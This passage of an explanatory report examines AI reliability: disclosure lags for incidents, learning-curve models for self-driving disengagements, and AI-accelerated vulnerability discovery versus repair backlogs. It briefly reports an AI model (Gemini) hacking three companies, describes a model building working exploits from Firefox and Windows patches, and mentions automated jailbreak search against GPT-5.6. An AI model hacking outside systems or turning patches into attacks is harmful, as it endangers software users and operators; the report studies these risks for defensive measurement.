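None of these deadlines is counted from when the harm began, so a developer that rarely checks its records can still meet all of them. The 54 days before OpenAI found the Medicare breach wouldn't count under any of them, but the next 29 days would. If a 15-day limit from discovery had applied, it would have run out by August 27. The 72-hour limit is looser than it looks because it starts when the developer determines what happened, and a company could spend weeks validating the facts first.

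California's law probably didn't cover the Medicare breach, because it applies to "critical safety incidents," which mostly involve death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe. The reports it requires also go to government offices, so the owner of a vulnerable website might not be told.

### Why the published cases aren't a random sample

The dated cases include only faults that were both noticed and made public. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) makes clear that Google would not have disclosed the Gemini breaches, which are included only because of a newspaper. Hugging Face had announced its break-in before OpenAI knew who was responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet. Anthropic says it published more detail about its servers in 2025 than it normally does because the faults were unusually complicated.

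These choices distort the average in both directions. Engineers presumably fix many small faults within hours and never write about them, and leaving those out makes the average lag longer. Faults that nobody has found yet are also missing, and leaving those out makes it shorter. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach because it searched old records. A developer that has never made such a search will have a shorter list of incidents and, probably, a shorter average lag.

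The cases aren't independent either. One misconfigured test at Irregular produced incidents at Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, so treating them as four cases would count one mistake four times. The table also covers only a handful of companies, so the differences between rows may reflect how each company monitors its systems more than how hard the faults were to find.

Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymized summary of the incident reports it receives. The summaries should include incidents that companies would never have announced, but only those serious enough for the law to cover.

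## Do AI systems become more reliable as their flaws are fixed?

Some AI systems do become more reliable, at least by some measures. The fullest public test covers four companies' self-driving cars in California from 2017 to 2019. Two of the companies clearly reduced the rate at which their cars left autonomous mode. No comparable public records appear to exist for chatbots or AI agents, so outsiders can't tell whether their failures follow a learning curve.

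Learning-curve models depend on four conditions that AI systems often don't meet. The system has to stay the same between repairs, but a developer may change an agent's instructions, its tools and the documents it searches in the same week. The mix of uses also has to stay stable, but people keep finding new uses for AI products. Each repair has to remove one fault and add none, but retraining a model can change unrelated answers. Finally, someone has to record exposure, meaning how much the system is used, and AI developers rarely publish this.

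Pan and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which Faddi and colleagues (2025) trained a program to classify pictures, attacked it with subtly altered pictures and then retrained it. Growth models tracked the program's mistakes better when they accounted for the type and strength of the attacks. But accuracy could fall during retraining before it recovered, and a curve that only allows improvement can't describe that drop.

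### Disengagements per mile in California

*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous Vehicles* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2022) found that self-driving cars became more reliable at some of the four companies it studied. It analyzed the 479 disengagements that Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox reported over two years, as California required. The researchers modeled each car's disengagements as the miles it drove multiplied by an underlying rate that could change over time. They tried the Musa–Okumoto formula, two other standard formulas and a flexible curve.

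Pan and colleagues reanalyzed the same records more simply, using each company's monthly totals. In their model, the expected number of disengagements in month t is

miles driven × e^(α + βt)

where α sets the starting rate and β sets how fast the rate changes. A negative β means reliability growth. The table converts their estimates of β into percentages. The mileages and 95% ranges are calculated from the rates and standard errors they report.

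| Company | Miles driven | Monthly change in disengagements per mile | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.7 million | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 1.3 million | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 190,000 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 98,000 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Cruise and Pony AI improved by more than chance would explain. At Cruise's pace, its rate would halve about every ten months. Zoox's rate stayed roughly flat, but the company drove so few miles that a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

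Waymo's result depends on how much random variation the analysis allows for. In a Poisson model, the variance of each monthly count equals its expected value. The variance of Waymo's counts was about twice that, perhaps because disengagements clustered in certain months or because the company changed its fleet or routes. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied the standard error by the square root of 2.03, raising it from 0.011 to 0.016. The estimate of β, −0.021, was 1.9 standard errors below zero before the correction and 1.3 after it. The usual threshold is about 2, so the evidence for a fall was borderline at first and weak after the correction. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest response was to keep monitoring rather than report progress.

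Waymo's cars may still have been improving, because the range includes a fall of 5% a month, which would halve the rate in about 13 months. Waymo had the lowest rate of the four, and learning curves flatten as the easier faults disappear. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, describe an obvious long-term decline in disengagements per mile as the technology matured. They had earlier fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's records and found them useful for forecasting disengagements. The two years in the table may come from a flatter part of the long-term decline.

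### When the safety driver stops intervening

A car with fewer disengagements isn't necessarily safer. Some disengagements happen when the car detects a problem and hands over control, and others when the human driver decides to take over. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a driver may take over unnecessarily because the traffic looks unfamiliar or the ride is uncomfortable. The driver and the car may also both miss a danger that, by luck, causes no accident, in which case no disengagement is recorded.

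The driver's behavior can change as well. People who supervise a car that rarely goes wrong may pay less attention or trust it too much. In a hypothetical example, a car makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles, and its driver corrects 90 of them. After a year of mostly uneventful trips, the driver is less alert and corrects only 60. Disengagements per mile have fallen by a third, which would look like reliability growth on a graph, but the car makes as many mistakes as before, and uncorrected mistakes have risen from 10 to 40.

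Zhao and colleagues add that judging companies by this rate gives them a reason to improve the rate instead of safety. The rate also covers only testing with a human ready to take over. The California figures are almost seven years old, so they are weak evidence about the cars on the road today.

### Is the newest version better than the last?

Zhao and colleagues object that a falling trend doesn't show that the latest update was an improvement. This would be a problem even with a perfect measure of danger. Suppose a developer releases twenty updates to a car's software, and each of the first nineteen makes the car a little safer. A growth model will forecast that the twentieth is safer still. If that update made the car much less safe, the forecast won't change until the new version starts to fail on the road.

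Developers can reduce this risk by testing each version and comparing it with the previous one. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every update as a repair, retesting whatever it might have affected and comparing failure rates before and after. This works well when failures are frequent. At Waymo's average rate, 100,000 miles of driving would produce about 8 disengagements, or about 17 if an update had doubled the rate. If the company treated 14 or more as a warning, it would catch the doubling about three times in four, with a 4% chance of a false alarm. (These figures assume ordinary Poisson variation. Waymo's counts varied more than that, so it would need more miles.)

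It is much harder to check whether an update has made fatal crashes more likely. Zhao and colleagues use a rate of 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States. With no other evidence, a company's cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

Their own method, conservative Bayesian inference, lets a company count evidence from outside the road test. Suppose engineers are 90% confident before the test that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, perhaps because they have thoroughly checked its simple emergency-stop system. They don't have to specify how likely every other failure rate is. The method uses the possibility least favorable to the claim, which here is a 10% chance that the car is only just worse than a human driver.

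The odds are therefore 9 to 1 in the car's favor at the start, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, so the distance n must satisfy

9 × e^(n(p − ε)) = 19

where p is the human rate and ε is one-hundredth of it. The answer is about 69 million miles. If the engineers had been only 10% confident at the start, they would need 476 million miles, more than the simple calculation requires.

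If the company updates the software after the car completes the 69 million miles, the further testing needed depends on how sure the engineers are that the update did no harm.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If the engineers are 80% confident that the update is an improvement, the new version needs more than twice as much testing as the old one did, even though they already have 69 million miles of good results. Their 90% confidence applied to the old version's design, and they have no separate evidence of that kind for the new one. Its safety case therefore depends on a comparison with the old version that they think has a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

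No company could drive that far after every update. Zhao and colleagues suggest other ways to raise confidence that an update is harmless, including testing it in simulators, rerunning a library of past failures and limiting what the system can learn. These methods could eventually justify relying on the trend, but Zhao and colleagues say nobody has yet made a sound argument that every update improves safety, and that making one may be impossible.

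### Errors that debugging can't remove

Fixing the code doesn't prevent failures caused by the limits of an AI technique. *Assessment of the reliability of AI programs* (Bastani and Chen, 1990) adds a constant failure rate to the Musa–Okumoto model to account for these failures.

*On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) analyzes this for programs that make plans under time pressure, such as choosing a route for a combat aircraft. It divides the constant part into failures where the program's rules of thumb produce a poor plan and failures where the program runs out of time. A faster computer would reduce only the second kind.

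If c is the constant part, the probability of failure after i test runs is

λ₀ / (λ₀θi + 1) + c

where λ₀ is the initial failure probability due to bugs and θ sets how much each repair reduces it. The table shows an invented case in which λ₀ is 0.1, θ is 0.05 and c is 0.01.

| Test runs so far | Failures per 1,000 runs from bugs | Failures per 1,000 runs from the technique's limits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
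| 0 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 16.7 | 10 | 26.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 12.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 10 | 10.2 |

The first 1,000 runs reduce the failure rate by about three-quarters. Going from 10,000 runs to 100,000 reduces it by only 15%, and no amount of debugging will bring it below 10 per 1,000. An engineer who fitted an ordinary learning curve to the early results could miss this floor and promise a much lower failure rate than the program could achieve.

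Testers have to sort failures by cause to estimate the floor. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a program plans poorly on missions 2, 8 and 25, so the estimated rate is 3 in 25, or about one in eight. A programmer can often tell a coding mistake from a weak planning rule, but with a language model it may be impossible to tell whether a wrong answer came from bad training examples, which the developer could correct, or from a limit of the model itself.

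The floor isn't necessarily permanent either. A developer can replace the model with a better one or add a separate program to catch its mistakes, just as a faster computer helps a planner meet its deadlines. Either change would lower c in the formula, and debugging would continue from there. A change in how the system is used could also raise c. Bastani and Chen were writing about a much older kind of AI, so we would need data to tell whether today's language models have such a floor. It would take a lot of data, because a short record like Zoox's can look flat even while a system is improving.

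### Seven years of outages

Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, studied seven years of outages at machine-learning services used by billions of devices. Outages fell substantially, especially after the first 40 months, but increased or stayed level during some periods.

Yim argues that traditional growth models don't suit such services because programmers update the services daily or weekly. Many of the models assume a fixed number of faults, but updates keep adding new ones, and some old ones disappear when the company drops a feature. The recorded causes of outages are consistent with this argument. Over the last three years, experiments were a cause of 18.6% of outages and migrations of 9.0%, while only 2.9% involved the machine learning itself. For more than half of the outages, none of the types of cause Yim examined was recorded, so the true shares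 could be quite different.

The statistical evidence against growth models is weaker than the argument against them. Yim fitted 56 standard probability distributions to the outage counts, but not the growth models. Yim concluded that models with one parameter are too simple because the two distributions that fitted best each had two adjustable parameters, but Crow's model, Goel–Okumoto and Musa–Okumoto also have two. A uniform distribution, roughly what a steady rate of outages would produce, also fitted the monthly data well, so the test could not distinguish between very different patterns.

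Yim then tried to forecast each month's outages without a theory of how engineers find and fix faults. Over six years, the best forecasts came from TimesFM, an AI model trained on many kinds of data that change over time, but its average error was only 1.3% smaller than that of a simple average of the previous six months. In the last two years, when outages varied less, simple averages did better than TimesFM. A simple average may therefore be enough for an operator who wants to know how many outages to expect next month, though it can't show which repairs worked.

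### AI agents and hidden failures

New AI agents may have basic faults that hide subtler ones from testers. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, showed this with a system for checking company accounts. They created 120 sets of fictional financial documents and put one error, such as a wrong total or an impossible date, into each of 100 sets. They also ran the system on error-free versions for comparison, making 220 runs in all.

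The system had two known faults. It read every document as an invoice, and the part meant to compare documents received nothing to compare. Monitoring revealed that the system was badly connected, but the results looked the same whether or not the documents contained errors. The monitoring tools produced 10,453 findings and sent 243 to people for review. Of those, 220 came from stray files in the test setup and 23 reflected the system's own behavior.

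Repairing a large fault that hides many smaller ones can increase the number of recorded failures. This makes learning curves hard to interpret, because a manager looking only at the count might conclude that the repair had made things worse. Anthropic similarly exposed an older compiler fault when it removed a workaround.

Boston and colleagues propose monitoring AI agents in three stages. Developers would first find faults in how the parts fit together, then look for errors in the agent's work, and finally use growth models to track reliability. Their experiment tested only the first stage, on a single system with artificial documents. They acknowledge that their claims about the other two stages are predictions. Testing those claims would require following a system long enough to see whether its failures became measurable after repairs. Four of the five authors work for one company, Reins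 AI, so a test by an independent group would be especially useful.

### Has reliability kept up with ability?

According to Boston and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The paper also showed that a single success rate hides important differences in how agents behave. An agent may give different results when it repeats a task, fail when someone rewords the instructions, or be confident when it is wrong.

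AI agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they complete a given task. In a hypothetical example, one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%, but if they attempt each task eight times, the first succeeds every time on only 43% of tasks, compared with 90% for the second. The second agent's users can learn which tasks to avoid, and its developers can reproduce the failure and try to fix it.

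A more capable agent fails less often in the sense that it completes more tasks, but Rabanser and colleagues found that its other weaknesses may have improved much less. Their measurements date from early 2026, so they don't cover models released since. Comparing agents also doesn't show how much any particular fix helped. Measuring that would require failure rates from before and after the fix.

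### Failures per task or per action?

Public incident records can't supply those rates because they don't include how much each system was used. Hong and colleagues judged that 72 of 126 cases in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports, involved reliability. People died or were injured in 29 of the 72, or 40%. Journalists are much more likely to report a death than a wrong answer that a user noticed and ignored, so that percentage can't be applied to AI failures in general.

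Developers who want to publish a rate must also choose what to divide by. For agents, Pan and colleagues suggest dividing by hours spent on tasks or by the number of tool calls (times an agent uses a piece of software).

Whether failures are counted per task or per tool call can reverse the result. Suppose an agent fails 10 times in 1,000 tasks, making 10 tool calls per task. Its successor takes on longer tasks, with 50 tool calls each, and fails 20 times in 1,000. Failures per task have doubled, but failures per 1,000 tool calls have dropped from 1 to 0.4. A customer who buys completed tasks would say the agent had become less reliable, while an engineer studying its individual actions would say it had improved. Both would be right, and a fair comparison would need the two versions to do the same tasks.

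## Does faster flaw-finding by AI lead to faster fixes?

AI systems now find software flaws much faster than people did. Large companies have so far repaired reported flaws about as quickly as before, and in some cases faster. But maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, haven't fixed most of the flaws that outsiders report to them in bulk. These measurements come from ordinary software because AI developers don't publish comparable ones for their models.

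### When reports outrun repairs

Flaw reports waiting to be fixed form a queue, which grows without limit as long as reports arrive faster than the team can fix them. In an invented example, a team can fix 12 flaws a week, so it keeps up if it receives 10 reports a week. If an AI tool raises that to 30, the backlog grows by 18 a week and reaches 936 after a year. Even if the reports then stopped, the team would need another 78 weeks to clear it.

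Waits can be long even when a team has capacity to spare, because reports arrive in bunches and some repairs take longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, the team handles one flaw at a time, and both the gaps between reports and the repair times vary at random. If the team receives R reports a week and can fix C, the average number of weeks from report to repair is

1/(C − R).

For this team, that is half a week at 10 reports a week, a full week at 11 and five weeks at 11.8.

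A growing backlog doesn't always show up in repair times. If the team works through reports in order, a flaw reported at the end of the first year waits about 78 weeks. If it always takes the newest reports first, it fixes 12 of each week's 30 flaws within days and never gets to the other 18. The median time to fix stays under a week because it counts only fixed flaws, even as the backlog grows to 936. The problem is visible only in the share of flaws fixed, which is 40%.

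### A simulated backlog

Thirty reports a week can't continue forever unless the software keeps gaining flaws. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models this with a pool of hidden flaws in each of an organization's systems. New code adds flaws to the pool, and testers find a certain share of the pool in each period. AI multiplies that share by a factor k. The backlog grows when

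θ × k × s × U > C

where U is the number of hidden flaws, s is the share that testers would find without AI, θ is the fraction of findings worth acting on, and C is again the repair capacity.

This makes the forecast for the invented team less bleak, though still bad. Suppose its software starts with 2,000 hidden flaws, programmers add 8 a week, and every finding is worth acting on. Testers used to find 0.5% of the hidden flaws each week, or 10 at the start, and AI triples that to 30. As fewer hidden flaws remain, reports fall toward 8 a week, because testers can't keep finding flaws faster than programmers add them. The backlog peaks at about 745 flaws after a little over two years, and the team clears it after about seven.

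Faghani also simulated 260 connected systems, in which a break-in at one could spread to others, and sped up the discovery of flaws by up to ten times. Backlogs grew, and attackers took over important systems sooner. The simulation assumes that an overloaded team gets worse at choosing which flaws to fix first, and that attackers may use AI to build attacks faster.

Faghani writes in the abstract that in networks built around a few hubs, weakening the connections between systems can limit the spread of a break-in better than faster repair. But faster repair did better in the detailed results for such a network with discovery eight times as fast. Doubling repair capacity lowered the damage score to 0.66, compared with 0.83 for weakening the connections by 60%. Doing both gave 0.62. None of these numbers describes a real organization. For example, Faghani had to choose how strongly a backlog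 helps a break-in spread, because most organizations can't observe it directly.

### Repair times in public records

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review that has not yet been peer reviewed, compares such predictions with public records. The CVE List, the main public register of software vulnerabilities, gained 89,749 records between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. AI probably caused some of this rise, but nobody knows how much. Fewer than 3% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, and most don't name any tool.

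Repair times changed much less. Google's Chrome browser team took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days.

The lower median for AI reports is encouraging but hard to interpret. The flaws may have been more urgent or easier to fix, or the reports may have been clearer. Most of these reports are also recent, so if the median counts only finished fixes, it does not yet include the slowest ones.

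The review's other source was the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days to release a fix. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of the program's advisories. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter had a median of 148 days, the highest in the series, but its data cover only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws. None of the advisories in the sample credits an AI system. The sample can therefore show whether a large number of AI findings has delayed other fixes, but not how long vendors take to fix the flaws that AI finds.

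Both sets of figures stop when the vendor has a repair. Users may install it much later.

### Most bulk reports stay open

Lbath and colleagues found a much larger difference in whether maintainers fixed a flaw at all. The table gives their figures for several reporting programs. The figures for OSS-Fuzz, Project Zero and syzbot, which are older programs, predate AI-based discovery.

| Program | How reports reach the maintainers | Flaws reported | Share fixed |
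|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Through the maintainers' own workflow | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Project Zero | Selected reports | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Selected reports | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
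| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |

Maintainers fixed between 5% and 26% of the flaws in bulk reports. The share was already about as low before AI tools arrived for flaws reported by syzbot, which tests the Linux kernel automatically. AI has since greatly increased the number of reports.

The programs aren't strictly comparable, because they looked at different software and some reports were newer than others or concerned less serious flaws. In July, Garrity (2026), a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, counted only 27 released patches for 1,611 AI-discovered flaws. Many of those flaws had not yet reached their 90-day disclosure deadline, so some of the delay was to be expected.

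Some reports are also wrong. Lbath and colleagues cite figures in which the share of valid reports ranges from about 5% at the software project curl in 2025 to 97% at another project, wolfSSL. In Faghani's model, only valid findings join the repair queue, but a person still has to read the invalid ones. If checking a report takes a tenth as long as fixing a flaw, 95 false reports take as much time as 9 or 10 repairs.

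Companies that searched their own code did better. Lbath and colleagues cite three vendors that shipped many times more fixes than before. Such a company can decide how fast to search and assign more engineers to repairs, while an outside maintainer can't control how many reports come in and often doesn't control the budget.

### The Project Glasswing comparison

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used the launch to estimate the model's effect.

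Mosk compared disclosures by 13 organizations that had access with those by 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using its models, from six months before the launch to six months after it. If disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups, any extra growth among the 13 organizations is the effect of access.

Disclosures by the Glasswing group rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more vulnerabilities per organization each month. Disclosures of serious vulnerabilities rose even more. The Chinese firms are smaller and follow different disclosure rules, so Mosk also compared the group with 26 large firms from other countries. The rise in that comparison was only about 40%, but the comparison had to end in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June.

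Mosk tested whether repairs slowed down, using 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to vendors. Repair times at the Glasswing vendors fell by about 28% relative to those at other vendors. The 95% range runs from 54% shorter to 13% longer, so a slowdown of more than about 13% is unlikely. The data don't show that repairs sped up, because the range includes zero change.

A second measure, the share of these flaws fixed within 90 days, was too imprecise to show whether fixes got faster. The share was 28% for the Glasswing vendors before they had access, and the estimated change ranged from a fall of 28 percentage points to a rise of 55. Mosk's figures were more precise for Linux distributions, which pass fixes on to their users. The distributions' median time to ship a fix for a Glasswing vulnerability stayed at one day.

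The main weakness is that Mosk could study only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, most of them still undisclosed, but the extra disclosures were only about 470 a month across the whole group. The other flaws may be waiting for repair, so vendors could be fixing the newest reports quickly while their backlog grows, like the invented team. Vendors also have a reason to prioritize the Zero Day Initiative's reports, because those come with a deadline and flaws a company finds in its own code may not.

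Lbath and colleagues also relied on the Zero Day Initiative, so the two studies' agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate records. Together, the studies make it unlikely that AI has badly slowed repairs of flaws reported in the usual way, but they don't measure how long the flaws newly found inside these companies have gone unfixed.

Faster searching at some companies may also add to the backlog of unfixed flaws at others. Mosk followed outside researchers who had worked on the Glasswing group's code. Compared with researchers who had not, a researcher who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and roughly 2.5 times as many in other vendors' software. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch. Mosk sees the shift toward other vendors' software as a benefit to the rest of the software world, which it is if those vendors have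 the staff to fix the flaws.

### Are attackers getting faster?

A backlog matters more if attackers can use each flaw sooner, but published figures seem to conflict on whether this is happening. Lbath and colleagues found no clear change in the time between a vulnerability's publication and its addition to the list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Among vulnerabilities listed within 90 days, the median wait was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, reports that the median for the same list fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. The figures may differ because Lbath and colleagues left out waits of more than 90 days, which lowers the median.

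VulnCheck keeps a larger list. Its report *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that the median time from a vulnerability's publication to the first evidence of an attack dropped from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The 2026 median covers only the 495 vulnerabilities with new evidence of attacks in those six months, including older ones, so it depends on the mix of old and new. If the number of newly published vulnerabilities jumps, attackers have more new ones to choose from, and the median can fall even if they attack each vulnerability no sooner than before.

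Garrity's other figures suggest that early attacks have not increased much. Attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, close to the figures for 2024 and 2025. The share under attack by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. Mosk also found no clear change in how many of the Glasswing group's vulnerabilities attackers exploited, though his data rule out a doubling but not a smaller rise.

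Attackers had already become much faster before AI could find vulnerabilities in real software. Lbath and colleagues cite estimates from the security firm Mandiant that in 2018 and 2019 the first known attack came an average of 63 days after the patch. By 2023 the average had fallen to 5 days, and by 2025 attacks began an average of about 7 days before the patch.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott et al., 2026) measured how fast an AI model could build attacks from patches in a laboratory. Attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes by comparing the old code with the new. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, gave Mythos Preview 18 patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. The model built working exploits for eight of the flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight within about 12 hours. Mozilla's fixes had typically been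 visible in its public code for 19 days before the release that delivered them to users.

The model also built eight exploits from 21 Windows patches, without access to the source code, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organization's devices.

The test conditions favored the model. Each reported time was the fastest of three attempts, and the Firefox tests used only the JavaScript engine, not the whole browser. A real attacker would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its model is powerful, but others have reported such results too. According to Lbath and colleagues, researchers used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to develop attacks on six Firefox releases from public information alone.

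The laboratory results show what attackers could do, while the lists include only attacks that someone detected. Attackers may not yet use these models widely, or the lists may be missing some of their attacks. If real attacks start to follow patches within hours, a quick patch will protect only the people who install it quickly. But Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time organizations take to patch grew by 11 days in a year.

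### What carries over to AI models

The software that serves AI models is ordinary software, so these results should apply to it fairly directly. Weaknesses in the models themselves are different, though developers have begun to automate the search for those too. OpenAI fixed the universal jailbreak that its automated search found in GPT-5.6, but UK AISI's testers kept finding others.

An AI developer has some advantages over the maintainers who receive bulk reports. It controls its own model, much as the three vendors that shipped so many fixes control their code. If the model runs on the developer's servers, users don't have to install anything. Attackers can't compare the old and new versions line by line, as Mythos Preview did with Firefox, though they can still send prompts to see what has changed. These advantages don't extend to copies of an open-weight model that other people already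 hold.

Retraining can also deal with many reports at once, so more reports need not mean a longer wait. If a developer starts a new round of training every four weeks and includes every jailbreak reported since the last one, a report will wait two weeks on average for the next round to start, whether there are ten reports or a thousand. This works only if the training corrects all the weaknesses together without making the model worse at other things.

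Checking whether a fix worked is harder for AI models than for ordinary software. Xiao and colleagues could test a Firefox exploit automatically by running it on the old and repaired versions, and counting it only if it worked on the old one and failed on the repaired one. A jailbreak may work only once in 20 tries, so one failed attempt doesn't show that the repair worked.

Even for ordinary software, Lbath and colleagues found less evidence about repairing flaws than about finding them. On one set of past vulnerabilities, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reader on about 85% of the fixes. OpenAI says engineers withdrew only 0.53% of the fixes made by the Defense Factory, its AI system for repairing partners' software. That is a good result, but it leaves out any bad fixes that nobody noticed.

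A developer can automate some of the checking for models as well. Trying 500 old jailbreaks 60 times each takes 30,000 runs, which computers can do without human help. Checking whether retraining has caused a new problem is much harder to automate, because nobody has a list of the prompts that would reveal it.
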